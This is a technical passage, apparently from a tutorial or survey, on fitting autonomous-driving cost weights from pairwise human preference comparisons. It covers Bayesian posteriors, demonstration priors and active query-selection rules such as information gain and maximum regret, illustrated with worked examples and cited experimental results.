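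When features rise and fall together, the split of weight between them is arbitrary. Suppose the team replaces harshness with acceleration and jerk, and the two trajectories in each pair always differ by as much in acceleration as in jerk. The answers then determine only the sum of the two weights. If that sum is 1, the squared penalty is smallest when each weight is 0.5, whereas a penalty on absolute values is the same for every split into non-negative weights. The split makes no difference as long as the features move together. But a planner that searches thousands of candidates may find one with gentle acceleration and high jerk, and its cost will depend on a split that the raters' answers did not determine.

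Irrelevant features also make learning harder. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) compared a small set of designed features with the 96 raw variables of an insulin-dosing simulator. It measured success by a rank correlation, which is 1 when the learned reward ranks trajectories exactly as the true one does and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On two different true rewards, the designed features reached 0.74 and 0.71, while the raw variables reached 0.44 and 0.07. The raw variables did worse partly because the selection method favoured pairs that differed in variables irrelevant to the objective.

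### Scale and rater noise

Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, separates the raters' consistency from their preferences with a rationality coefficient $\beta$ that multiplies the reward. In terms of costs, the probability of picking A is $1/(1+\exp(-\beta\,w\cdot d))$, which depends on $\beta$ and $w$ only through their product. Weights of (1, 1, 2) with $\beta=2$ give the same probabilities as weights of (2, 2, 4) with $\beta=1$, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two.

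Researchers usually settle the matter by convention. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, limit the length of the weight vector to 1. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) uses the same limit. But if $\beta$ is also fixed, the limit caps how consistent a rater can appear. In the running example, $d$ has a length of 0.79, so with $\beta=1$ no permitted weights can give A a probability above 0.69, even if the rater picked A every time. The team can avoid this by estimating $\beta$ along with the weights, or by fitting the weights freely and rescaling them afterwards.

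The scale of the weights does not affect a planner that uses only the learned cost, but it matters once engineers add a fixed term, such as a penalty of 5 for crossing a solid line. If the next group of raters has the same tastes but answers more consistently, the fitted weights might double, and the penalty would then count for half as much relative to the learned cost. Rescaling the weights to a standard length before adding such terms prevents this.

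### The posterior over weights

A single fitted set of weights doesn't show which other sets would have fitted almost as well. The Bayesian version of the fit keeps track of all of them. It starts from a prior, $P(w)$, which says how plausible each set of weights is before any answers. The posterior is the updated distribution:

$$P(w\mid\text{answers})\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_i P(\text{answer}_i\mid w).$$

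Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each answer depends only on the weights and the pair shown, not on earlier answers. This assumption is doubtful when someone sees the same pair twice and remembers their first answer.

Suppose the only candidates are the careful weights (1, 1, 2) and the hurried weights (2, 1, 1), and both are equally likely at first. A rater with the careful weights picks A with probability 0.62, and a rater with the hurried weights picks A with probability 0.35. After one answer of "A", the probability of the careful weights is 0.62/(0.62 + 0.35), or about 64%. After three such answers it is 84%. After one "A" and one "B" it is about 51%, so inconsistent answers help little in identifying the right weights.

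The regularised fit is a special case. A penalty of $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero with a variance of $1/(2\lambda)$ for each weight, and the weights that minimise the loss are the peak of the posterior. The curvature of the loss roughly shows how much the answers narrow the posterior. With a prior centred on (1, 1, 2) with a standard deviation of 1, a single answer about A and B reduces the uncertainty along $d$ by about 7%, and 20 similar answers reduce it by about half. These answers don't reduce the uncertainty in directions perpendicular to $d$, so asking about many similar pairs is a poor use of raters' time.

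With three weights, a computer can calculate the posterior on a grid, since fifty values per weight make only 125,000 combinations. Seven weights make about 780 billion, so researchers draw samples instead, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which Bıyık and colleagues use, starts from some set of weights and proposes a small random change. If the proposed weights have a higher posterior probability, the algorithm moves to them. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one. After many repetitions, the visited weights are distributed approximately according to the posterior.

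With a flat prior and one answer of "A", the algorithm accepts a proposed move from the careful weights to the hurried ones with probability 0.35/0.62, or about 56%. It always accepts the reverse move. Because it needs only these ratios, it doesn't have to compute the total that would turn the product into a proper probability.

Bıyık and Sadigh draw 1,000 samples with an adaptive version of this algorithm. To save time, they replace the Bradley–Terry probability of an answer with a simpler function. For an answer of "A", written in terms of costs, it is the smaller of 1 and $\exp(w\cdot d)$. This treats all weights that predict the answer correctly as equally good, however confident the prediction. The change makes little difference in the running example, where an answer of "A" raises the odds of the careful weights over the hurried ones by a factor of 1.82 instead of 1.76.

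The average of the samples is the usual estimate of the weights, and their spread measures the remaining uncertainty. The planner can rank its candidates under each sample. If candidate A ranks first under 950 of 1,000 samples, the uncertainty hardly matters for that decision, even if individual weights still vary widely. Bıyık notes that this kind of fitting becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows, while gradient-based training of a neural network usually gives only a single estimate. A linear cost with a handful of features has few enough parameters to keep the full distribution.

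### Demonstrations as a prior

Recorded drives are one source for the prior. Bıyık and colleagues assume that a person is exponentially more likely to demonstrate a trajectory the higher its reward. In terms of costs, their prior after seeing demonstrations $\tau_D$ is

$$P_0(w)\;\propto\;P(w)\,\exp\Big(-\beta_D\,w\cdot\sum_{D}\phi(\tau_D)\Big),$$

where $\beta_D$ says how far to trust the demonstrations. If a driver demonstrates the slow pass A, its cost is 1.2 under the careful weights and 1.9 under the hurried ones. With $\beta_D=1$, the demonstration favours the careful weights by a factor of $\exp(0.7)$, or about 2.

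The formula leaves out the alternatives the driver had. In a traffic jam, every possible trajectory has a long delay, so a recorded jam counts as evidence that the driver doesn't mind delay, even though they had no choice. A team can correct this by dividing $\exp(-\beta_D C(\tau_D))$ by the sum of the same expression over the planner's candidates for that moment. This takes more computation, but then only trade-offs the driver could make affect the prior.

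Bıyık and colleagues tested their prior in a simple simulator of highway driving. The features were distance from the lane centre, speed, heading and the smallest distance to another car. The simulated user had known weights, gave near-optimal demonstrations and then answered the algorithm's comparison queries. The researchers measured the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, which equals 1 when the ratios between the weights are exactly right, whatever their scale. One demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons without a demonstration. However, the driving can still be wrong when the cosine is high. The cosine between the careful and the hurried weights is 0.83, although one planner would pass slowly and the other quickly.

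More demonstrations did not always help. In the driving simulation, three were better than one only during the first 10 comparisons. On a simulated robot arm, where good demonstrations are harder to give, three were worse than one but better than none. Poor demonstrations concentrate the prior around the wrong weights, which the comparisons then have to correct. The paper recommends a single demonstration.

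In one study, 15 people trained a real robot arm with two methods, one using five demonstrations and no comparisons, the other using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred the result of the second method but did not find it easier to use, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each comparison. Participants gave demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard, which many found difficult. Experienced drivers would probably give better demonstrations in a car, so the advantage of comparisons could be smaller there.

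For a passenger's preferences, the greater risk is bias. The students in the study by Basu and colleagues mostly preferred a more defensive style than their own, so their own driving would make the initial fit too aggressive. A low $\beta_D$ limits the effect of this bias. Demonstrations should still come first, because the algorithm can then use them to choose its questions. The order has no effect on the posterior once the data are fixed. In simulations with 100 random users, collecting the demonstration first gave a small but consistent advantage.

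### From fitted cost to controller

Krupa and colleagues tested a controller that minimised a cost fitted in this way. The controller had to bring three masses joined by springs to rest by pushing on the outer two. The cost was a weighted sum of squares and products of the positions, speeds and forces, so it was linear in its 24 weights.

*Learning Driving Cost Functions from Comparisons of Trajectories* generated 50 trajectories with randomly tuned controllers, paired them at random and used a known cost to label the better one in each pair, without noise. It then fitted the weights by logistic regression with a very small penalty, which took one to two seconds. An MPC controller minimised the fitted cost in 200 simulated runs. The last column of the table gives the average true cost of those runs, relative to that of a controller using the true weights.

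| Source of the weights | Correct on 500 test pairs | Average true cost in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| 20 comparisons | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| 60 comparisons | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| 100 comparisons | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| 400 comparisons | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 comparisons | 99.8% | 1.01 |

Random weights got 82.6% of the pairs right, probably because the two trajectories in a pair started from different states and the one with the easier start was often preferred. Accuracy in this test is therefore weak evidence about the weights unless it is well above 80%.

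The fitted weights did not resemble the true ones. The fitted costs gave substantial weight to product terms, which the true cost did not contain. The controller still performed almost as well with the fitted weights as with the true ones, which shows that a fit can be useful without identifying each weight.

A second experiment used a preference that the cost could not represent exactly. The simulated rater preferred the trajectory that settled sooner, and chose the one with the smaller peak force when both settled at the same time. With 20 comparisons, the fitted cost predicted 90.6% of test pairs correctly, compared with 83.2% for random weights, but its controller had a median settling time of 16 steps, compared with 10 for random weights. Accuracy levelled off at 94% to 95%, with no gain from 400 to 1,000 comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the median settling time fell to 8 steps,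 but the average peak force was more than four times as high as with random weights.

The reported accuracies are slightly optimistic because, for each number of comparisons, the researchers fitted the cost 20 times from different starting points and kept the result with the highest accuracy on the test pairs. They needed several starts because they fitted the factors of the weight matrices instead of the weights, to keep the cost positive, and the loss is not convex in those factors. The experiment had no human raters, so it shows how many consistent answers the method needs but not how many a passenger would have to give.

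### Answers without noise, and pairs that differ in two features

When the answers contain no mistakes, the weights can be fitted without probabilities. Each answer becomes a constraint on the weights. In terms of costs, an answer of "A" requires $w\cdot d\ge\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$, "B" requires $w\cdot d\le-\varepsilon$, and "about equal" requires $w\cdot d=0$. Finding weights that satisfy all of these constraints is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this method with $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and keep every weight between −1 and 1.

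In the running example, the answer "A" requires

$$-0.6\,w_{\text{delay}}+0.1\,w_{\text{harshness}}+0.5\,w_{\text{clearance}}\ge 0.0001.$$

The careful weights, scaled down to (0.5, 0.5, 1), satisfy this constraint, and so do the weights (0, 0, 1). Both are equally good solutions to the programme, so the solver may return either. The hurried weights, scaled down to (1, 0.5, 0.5), violate the constraint, so a single answer permanently rules them out.

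This makes the method fragile with human raters. The careful rater picks A only 62% of the time, so the chance that ten such answers all agree with their true weights is less than 1%. If a rater answers "A" once and "B" once on the same pair, no weights satisfy both constraints, so the programme has no solution. Logistic regression would instead find weights that make the two trajectories nearly equal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the linear programme for noiseless simulated answers and for answers from a language model, and logistic regression for noisy simulated answers. A language model's answers can also be inconsistent, so they take the majority of three answers to each question, though this does not correct mistakes the model makes every time.

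In this method, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a small set of features and a plausible range for each. The algorithm then draws feature values at random from those ranges and treats each set of values as an imagined trajectory, without running a simulator. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features.

Limiting the differences in this way makes each answer easy to interpret. Suppose A scores 0.6 higher than B on delay and 0.5 lower on lack of clearance, and both are equally harsh. If a noiseless rater picks A, the weight on lack of clearance must be more than 1.2 times the weight on delay. If the rater picks B after the clearance gap shrinks to 0.25, the ratio must be less than 2.4. The careful rater's true ratio is 2, and a few more questions would narrow the range closely around it.

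Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the limit because they expected such pairs to be easier to judge, but they did not test its effect separately. Real trajectories rarely differ in only two features, since a car that passes wider usually changes its speed and steering too. A driving team could look for pairs of trajectories that are nearly equal on the remaining features. It could also show raters tables of feature values instead of videos, but the tables might describe trajectories that no car could drive, and it is an open question whether people can judge those.

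One of the three test domains was highway traffic, where the reward was meant to guide a group of automated vehicles. When the true reward was simply the average speed of all vehicles, 1,000 noiseless answers and 2,000 noisy ones each gave a rank correlation of 0.90. A harder reward combined speed, following distance and gentle acceleration, and dropped to zero after a collision. When a language model answered the questions from a realistic written description of that reward, the correlation was close to zero. Asking a language model to write the reward function directly gave a higher correlation, 0.27. A more detailed description raised the learned reward's correlation to 0.20, with an equally large standard error.

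The harder reward is also closer to an ordinary driving cost. Its penalties for short gaps and strong acceleration apply only past a threshold, so a weighted sum can match it only if the features already include those thresholds. In the insulin domain, the same method with a realistic description reached 0.85 and 0.89 on the two true rewards, compared with 0.27 and 0.79 for direct prompting. The poor highway result may therefore come from the features or from the language model's answers, and the experiment does not separate the two.

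## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Answers about similar pairs add little, so it matters which pairs the rater sees. Active learning uses the answers so far to choose the next pair. It is most useful with a single passenger, who may put up with 15 questions but not 300.

### The active-learning loop

The loop starts with a prior over the weights or with a fit to a few random comparisons. A selection rule scores each available pair of trajectories by how much the rater's answer would probably reveal about the weights. The rater compares the two trajectories in the highest-scoring pair, the algorithm updates the posterior, and the rule scores the pairs again.

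The algorithm can choose pairs from a pool that the planner generated in advance, or it can synthesise them by searching for new trajectories that would make a good question. Either way, both trajectories in a pair start from the same state.

Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Most rules are therefore greedy, choosing the best next question without planning the ones after it.

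To compare the rules, suppose again that the rater's weights are either careful (1, 1, 2) or hurried (2, 1, 1), with equal probability. A careful rater picks the slow pass A over the quick pass B with probability 0.62, and a hurried rater does so with probability 0.35.

### Volume removal

Before the algorithm rescales an updated posterior, its probabilities add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the volume that the latest answer removed. Sadigh and colleagues choose the pair that removes the most volume even if the rater gives the less helpful answer. As Bıyık and Sadigh write the rule, it solves

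$$\max_{(A,B)}\ \min\Big\{\mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(A\mid w)\big],\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(B\mid w)\big]\Big\},$$

where $P(A\mid w)$ is the probability that a rater with weights $w$ picks A, and $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over the posterior. For the two passes, the average probability of picking A is 0.49. An answer of "A" would remove 0.51 of the volume and an answer of "B" would remove 0.49, so the score is 0.49.

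Sadigh and colleagues synthesise each question by searching over the starting state, the movements of the other road users and the car's actions in both trajectories, allowing only trajectories that the car could physically drive. In their driving simulation, this method reached the desired reward sooner than methods that chose questions without active learning or did not synthesise them. They also proved a limit on the number of questions the method needs. When they tried it with real people, the learned preferences were very similar across participants, as were most of those in a later study by Bıyık and Sadigh.

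Volume removal has a serious flaw, however, because it gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories, as Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions*. Every set of weights gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so either answer removes half the volume. No pair can score higher, because the two quantities in the formula always add up to 1. But neither answer provides any information about the weights, since it lowers the probability of every set by the same factor.

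A good question can have the same score. Suppose the careful weights give a probability of 0.9 for one pair and the hurried weights give 0.1. The average is again 0.5, so volume removal rates this pair as highly as a pair of identical trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that the method works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck before it finds the best-scoring pair. Even then, it can produce questions whose options are too similar to choose between. Their example is a household robot that asks whether its user wants it to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

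The proof assumes that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. This is true in the Bradley–Terry model but not for the simplified function that Bıyık and Sadigh use for sampling, $\min(1, \exp(w\cdot d))$. If the selection rule used that function too, identical trajectories would score 0 and the good question would score 0.44. A team that uses volume removal should therefore check which function its code uses to score pairs.

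### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replace the removed volume with the expected information gain, which is the amount by which an answer should reduce the uncertainty about the weights. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. For a question with two answers, of which one has probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain. The information gain is then

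$$I=H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[P(A\mid w)]\big)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(P(A\mid w))\big].$$

The first term is large when the algorithm cannot predict the rater's answer. The formula subtracts the second term, which is large when the rater would find the choice close whatever their weights. The best questions are therefore those the rater can answer confidently but whose answers the algorithm cannot predict.

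For identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the pair with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, the first term is also 1 bit, but the second is 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. After either answer from the rater, one set of weights has a probability of 0.9.

The table compares four pairs, including one with the stop-and-wait trajectory from the previous section (delay 2.0, harshness 0.2, full clearance).

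| Pair | Careful rater picks the first | Hurried rater picks the first | Volume-removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical trajectories | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Slow pass A, quick pass B | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.05 bits |
| Quick pass B, stop-and-wait | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.12 bits |
| A pair that separates the raters well | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |

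Asking raters to choose between B and stopping is more than twice as informative as asking them to choose between A and B, even though the careful and hurried raters disagree about A and B and both would usually pick B over stopping. This is because a hurried rater hardly ever picks the long wait, while a careful rater often does. Volume removal ranks the question about A and B higher.

The most informative pair in the table is also the most extreme. Its probabilities would result, for example, if one trajectory had 2.2 more delay than the other and 2.2 less lack of clearance, whereas A and B differ by only 0.6 and 0.5. A planner's ordinary candidates may not include such a pair, and an algorithm that can synthesise trajectories freely may produce an absurd one.

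The algorithm estimates the averages from posterior samples, so the computation grows at the same rate as for volume removal. If the pairs come from a finite pool and sampling errors are negligible, greedy selection with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many questions is guaranteed to be at least $1-\varepsilon$ times as informative as the best sequence. For example, it needs at most about three times as many questions to reach 95% of the best possible information.

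Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on four simulated tasks, one of them driving near another car. They generated 500,000 random pairs for each task and drew 100 sets of true weights to simulate users. Information gain learned the weights faster on all four tasks, with or without an "about equal" option. The simulated users gave far fewer wrong answers to its questions than to those chosen by volume removal, but only slightly fewer than to random questions. Its advantage over random questions therefore comes mainly from how much the answers reveal about the weights.

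In the user study, 15 people answered questions in the driving simulation and in a simulation of a robot that tosses objects into baskets. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in each task, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier, and in the driving task they reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart. At the end, they compared the best trajectory under each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain. However, participants had first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers, and passengers who have not done this may answer less consistently.

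The rule also depends on the assumed model of the rater. If raters are twice as consistent as the model assumes, the gain from asking about A and B is 0.19 bits instead of 0.05. An error of that size can change which question looks best and when the algorithm should stop. Bıyık and colleagues suggest learning how consistent each user is.

### Asking in batches

Choosing questions one at a time makes people wait. Bıyık and Sadigh measured an average of 79.2 seconds per question for volume removal in a driving simulator, because each question required a new search and new posterior samples. Choosing ten questions at once reduced the average to about 5.5 seconds per question. For 150 questions, that is about 14 minutes of computation instead of 3.3 hours. However, a batch method may need more questions to learn the same amount. Several raters can also answer a batch in parallel if the aim is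 to learn one cost function for everyone.

This comparison somewhat favours the batch methods because they chose from 500,000 pregenerated pairs, while the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this, but argue that choosing one question at a time from the same pool would still be slow because it needs new posterior samples after every answer.

The simplest batch method takes the ten pairs with the highest scores, but these are often nearly identical. Suppose four sets of weights are equally likely, and one question separates the first two from the last two, with predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one of the answers. Asking it twice yields 0.74 bits of information in total. Asking it once and then asking an equally clear question that separates the first and third sets from the second and fourth yields 1.06 bits.

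Bıyık and Sadigh tried three ways to make a batch more varied. Each starts with the 200 pairs that score highest and compares them by their feature differences $d$:

- Medoid selection groups the pairs into ten clusters and takes the most central pair of each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but uses only pairs on the outer edge of the set.
- Successive elimination finds the two pairs that are closest together, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten remain.

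On an artificial task whose feature values could be set directly, choosing one question at a time learned the most per question, and choosing questions at random learned the least. Successive elimination was the best batch method on average. It was significantly better than taking the top ten or using medoids, but its lead over boundary medoids was less certain. On two of the other tasks, choosing one question at a time did poorly, perhaps because the search got stuck on bad questions.

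The guarantee for batches is weaker. It covers successive elimination and the top-ten method, which always keep the single best question, and it is based on the worst case, in which the other nine remove no volume. A method that asks ten questions per batch might need 30 times as many questions as the best strategy to remove 95% as much volume.

Swapping the left and right trajectories reverses every sign in $d$. The two orders of a pair can therefore have very different values of $d$ even though the comparison is the same, so a team that uses these methods should treat them as one question.

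Ten people also answered 150 driving questions chosen by successive elimination. The cost had features for lane position, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. After 70 answers, the learned weights produced safe and sensible steering in a test scene with a fixed speed. Eight of the ten had similar preferences. Of the other two, one preferred colliding to leaving the road, and the other saw some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The posterior was wider for these two.

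Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) suggest starting with small batches and making them larger, since the first answers are the most informative. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) still describe active questions as more informative but slower to compute and harder to ask in parallel, and they propose new batch methods.

### Different weights, same driving

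Volume removal and information gain are both ways of choosing questions to learn the weights. But a passenger cares about how the car drives, and many different weights can lead to the same driving. Suppose the planner in the running example can choose between A, B and stop-and-wait, and that delay and harshness each have a weight of 1. The planner chooses B if the clearance weight is below 1, A if it is between 1 and 12, and stop-and-wait if it is above 12. An algorithm could ask several questions to find out whether the clearance weight is 3 or 10, even though the car would drive A in either case.

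*Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) groups all sets of weights that have the same best path into an equivalence region. The algorithm keeps a probability for each region instead of each set of weights. If every set in a region favours the path the user picked, the algorithm multiplies the region's probability by $p$, the assumed accuracy of the user. If every set favours the other path, it multiplies by $1-p$. If the sets disagree, it multiplies by 0.5. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Each question compares the best path so far with a new one, and the algorithm picks the new path that should remove the most total probability from the regions before rescaling.

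The method counts regions and ignores their size. In the running example, if every clearance weight from 0 to 20 is equally likely, the region for B covers only 5% of the range. A method that removes volume gains little from confirming or ruling out such a small region, even though the answer would change how the car drives.

Wilde and colleagues tested their method on a mobile robot in an industrial building. Recruited users marked areas to avoid, one-way roads and speed limits on a map, which produced 26 to 52 rules. Simulated users then compared routes that broke different rules to save time. Within 30 questions, the method identified the right route in 70% of 180 trials, compared with 40% for volume removal. When simulated users gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, the method's success rate fell to 42% and volume removal's fell to 20%. Overestimating or underestimating the users' accuracy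 by 0.1 made little difference.

The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of rules, so the algorithm has to find regions by sampling and may miss some. Regions also depend on the scene. Clearance weights of 3 and 10 both lead to A here, but they could lead to different driving in a scene where passing wide takes much longer. A driving team would have to group weights by what the planner does in many scenes, which produces more and smaller regions.

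A region also says nothing about how bad a mistake would be. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, measure this with regret. Suppose trajectory $P$ is best under weights $w^P$, and $Q$ is best under $w^Q$. If the car drives $P$ for someone whose true weights are $w^Q$, the regret is

$$r(w^P,w^Q)=\frac{C(P;\,w^Q)}{C(Q;\,w^Q)},$$

where $C(P;\,w^Q)$ is the cost of $P$ under the weights $w^Q$. The algorithm adds the regrets in both directions, multiplies the sum by the posterior probabilities of the two sets of weights, and asks about the pair of trajectories with the highest result.

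If the planner can choose only between A and B, it chooses A with the careful weights and B with the hurried weights. Driving A for the hurried passenger has a cost of 1.9 instead of 1.3, so the regret is 1.9/1.3 = 1.46. Driving B for the careful passenger has a cost of 1.7 instead of 1.2, so the regret is 1.7/1.2 = 1.42. Clearance weights of 3 and 10 both lead to A, so their regret is 1 in both directions, the lowest possible value.

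If the algorithm multiplies the ratios by the probabilities, two very likely sets of weights with the same best trajectory can outscore a pair that would give a useful question. Subtracting 1 from each ratio first prevents this. Adding the same amount to every cost also changes the ratio, even though it doesn't affect any comparison. Adding 10 to both costs, for example, would lower the hurried passenger's regret from 1.46 to 1.05. The team therefore needs features with a meaningful zero, or it can use the difference in cost instead of the ratio.

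Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain in the driving simulation from *Asking Easy Questions*, using simulated users in 200 trials of ten questions each. They measured path error, which is how much more the learned trajectory costs than the best one, as a fraction of the best one's cost. Both costs are computed with the user's true weights. With the four original features, information gain estimated the weights more accurately, but the path errors were about the same. Maximum regret reduced path error faster in the early questions, and information gain was slightly ahead in the last two.

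The difference was larger with additional features, such as acceleration and minimum speed. Maximum regret brought the median path error close to zero after eight questions, while information gain still had an error of about 0.05 after ten. The questions chosen by maximum regret were also easier to answer, since two trajectories with a large regret differ clearly in cost. In the version with four features, the average probability of a correct answer was 94%, compared with 84% for information gain.

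Maximum regret chose from the best trajectories for 200 sampled sets of weights, while information gain chose from 500,000 random pairs. Wilde and colleagues report that letting information gain choose from the best trajectories too did not change the results on the driving tasks. They did not test either method with real people.

They also tested whether a low error in one scene predicts good driving in others. They created five new scenes by moving the other car's starting position, and evaluated 200 estimates for each of 40 simulated users. Path error in the new scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the original scene, but only 0.28 with error in the weights. With the additional features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. In a test with a mobile robot whose features referred to particular places on a map, neither error predicted performance on other routes. Path error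 in one scene is therefore a useful guide to performance in others when the features mean the same thing everywhere, as delay and clearance do.

### Uncertainty and diversity without a posterior

All of these rules need a posterior, or at least many plausible sets of weights. El Hasnaouy and colleagues propose two strategies that need only the single cost function from the latest fit.

One strategy chooses pairs from a pool. If the fitted cost predicts that the rater will pick the first trajectory with probability $p$, the score of the pair is

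$$a=U\times D,\qquad U=0.5-|p-0.5|,\qquad D=D_{\text{labelled}}+D_{\text{pair}}.$$

The uncertainty $U$ is highest when $p$ is 0.5. The diversity $D$ is the sum of two distances. $D_{\text{labelled}}$ is the distance from the pair to the most similar pair the rater has already judged, ignoring the order of the trajectories within each pair. $D_{\text{pair}}$ is the distance between the two trajectories in the pair, so it lowers $D$ when they are nearly identical. In the researchers' tests, using both distances generally worked better than using only one.

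This score takes little compute, but it is cruder than information gain. When $p$ is near 0.5, a single fitted cost does not show whether the rater would be indifferent or the weights are still uncertain. Since the rule adds the two distances, identical trajectories still get a positive score if they are far from every earlier pair. The distance also combines positions, speeds and control inputs, so changing the units can change which pair ranks first. A driving team could measure the distance between scaled features instead.

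The other strategy is query synthesis. The algorithm picks a starting state that is far from all earlier ones and generates two trajectories from it. One comes from an MPC controller that minimises the latest fitted cost, and the other from a controller picked at random from a set. After the rater answers, the algorithm refits the cost and adds the new controller to the set. The rater therefore judges what the learned controller would do. However, the method does not deliberately search for different styles of control, so it can get stuck on a mediocre one.

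El Hasnaouy and colleagues tested both strategies on the mass-and-spring system that Krupa and colleagues had used, which is much simpler than a car in traffic. They used the same coded rule to answer the questions without mistakes, with a short settling time as the first priority and a small peak force as the second.

The researchers started with 20 labelled pairs from ten random controllers, then used each strategy to choose 20 more pairs to label. Both strategies produced controllers that outperformed the ten original ones and a controller trained on 20 randomly chosen extra pairs. The researchers also trained a controller on all 300 available pairs and compared it with the others from 200 starting states.

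| Training comparisons | Average settling time | Longest settling time | Preferred to the controller with 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, the whole pool | 8.86 steps | 17 steps | – |
| 40, chosen by uncertainty and diversity | 8.48 steps | 13 steps | 101 of 200 |
| 40, with query synthesis | 9.55 steps | 19 steps | 98 of 200 |

Judged by the coded rule, 40 well-chosen comparisons were about as good as 300. The controller from query synthesis was slower on average than the 300-comparison controller, but when the two tied on time, its average peak force was about 40% lower. The controller that learned from the pool used about 10% more force than the 300-comparison controller when those two tied.

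The real saving is probably smaller. After each question, the researchers fitted the cost from two starting points and kept the fit whose controller had the shorter worst-case settling time in ten test runs. They note that with a human rater, choosing between the two fits would require another question. Twenty such choices would raise the total from 40 comparisons to at least 60. The 300-comparison controller may also be a weak benchmark, since the fitted cost cannot represent this preference exactly.

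### How to choose a rule

For a linear cost with a handful of features, information gain is a sensible default for choosing comparisons. The posterior takes little compute to sample, people have tested the questions in a driving simulation, and the rule avoids pairs that nobody can tell apart. A team can apply it to pairs of the planner's candidate trajectories in recorded or simulated scenes. To learn one general cost from many crowd workers, a team can use successive elimination to pick varied batches of pairs based on their information gain scores.

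Maximum regret is more attractive when there are many features, since the exact weights are then hard to learn and may not matter. It needs the best trajectory for every sampled set of weights. A planner that scores a list of candidates can find these trajectories easily by rescoring the same list with each set. MPC has to solve a new optimisation problem for each set, so the team would need to compute the trajectories in advance. The evidence for maximum regret comes only from simulated users, so a small trial with real raters should come first.

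The score based on uncertainty and diversity suits cost functions with too many parameters for a reliable posterior. There is little reason to try volume removal first, because information gain takes no more computation and avoids volume removal's main flaw. Preferential Bayesian optimisation also chooses comparisons, but uses them to search directly for good settings. It is covered in the section on learning one passenger's style.

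### When to stop

Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost $c$, in the same units as the information gain, and stop asking when no remaining pair has a gain greater than its cost. If every question costs 0.1 bits, it is worth asking for a comparison of B with stop-and-wait (a gain of 0.12 bits) but not of A with B (0.05 bits).

The cost can also reflect how hard a question is. In one version, it is lower when the trajectories differ much more in one feature than in any other:

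$$c=\epsilon-|d_{\text{largest}}|+|d_{\text{second largest}}|,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a constant. For A and B, the two largest differences are 0.6 and 0.5, so the cost is $\epsilon-0.1$. For B and stop-and-wait, they are 1.8 and 0.6, so the cost is $\epsilon-1.2$, and the rule favours this question even more strongly. Bıyık and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ using 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others. The rule stopped close to the best point on all four tasks.

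They also proved that stopping at this point is optimal, but the proof assumes the later questions are fixed in advance. An algorithm that chooses each question after seeing the previous answer can sometimes do better. A surprising answer might make two very different sets of weights equally likely, and a question that was hardly worth asking before would then become valuable. The rule could therefore stop too early, so it is safer to wait until several questions in a row have a gain below their cost.

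The team can decide when to stop asking questions by testing whether further answers would still change the driving. This is more practical than trying to decide how many bits of information a minute of a passenger's time is worth. The team can collect a set of typical scenes and check how much a passenger could lose if the planner used the average weights when another plausible set was correct. If the loss is small in nearly all the scenes, more questions have little practical value, even if the weights are still uncertain. The team should also set a maximum number of questions, because the loss may never become that small if the cost function lacks an important feature.

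### Hard questions and unrepresentative pairs

Active learning tends to produce difficult questions, because the answers to easy ones become predictable as the algorithm learns, and the remaining questions are often close calls. In the simulations by Wilde and colleagues, the median probability of a correct answer to an information-gain question fell to 0.9 by the third question, and individual questions varied widely. Information gain accounts for this difficulty only as far as the assumed model describes the rater. The model does not account for a cyclist being hard to see in the display, for example. An "about equal" option and a few repeated questions help here too.

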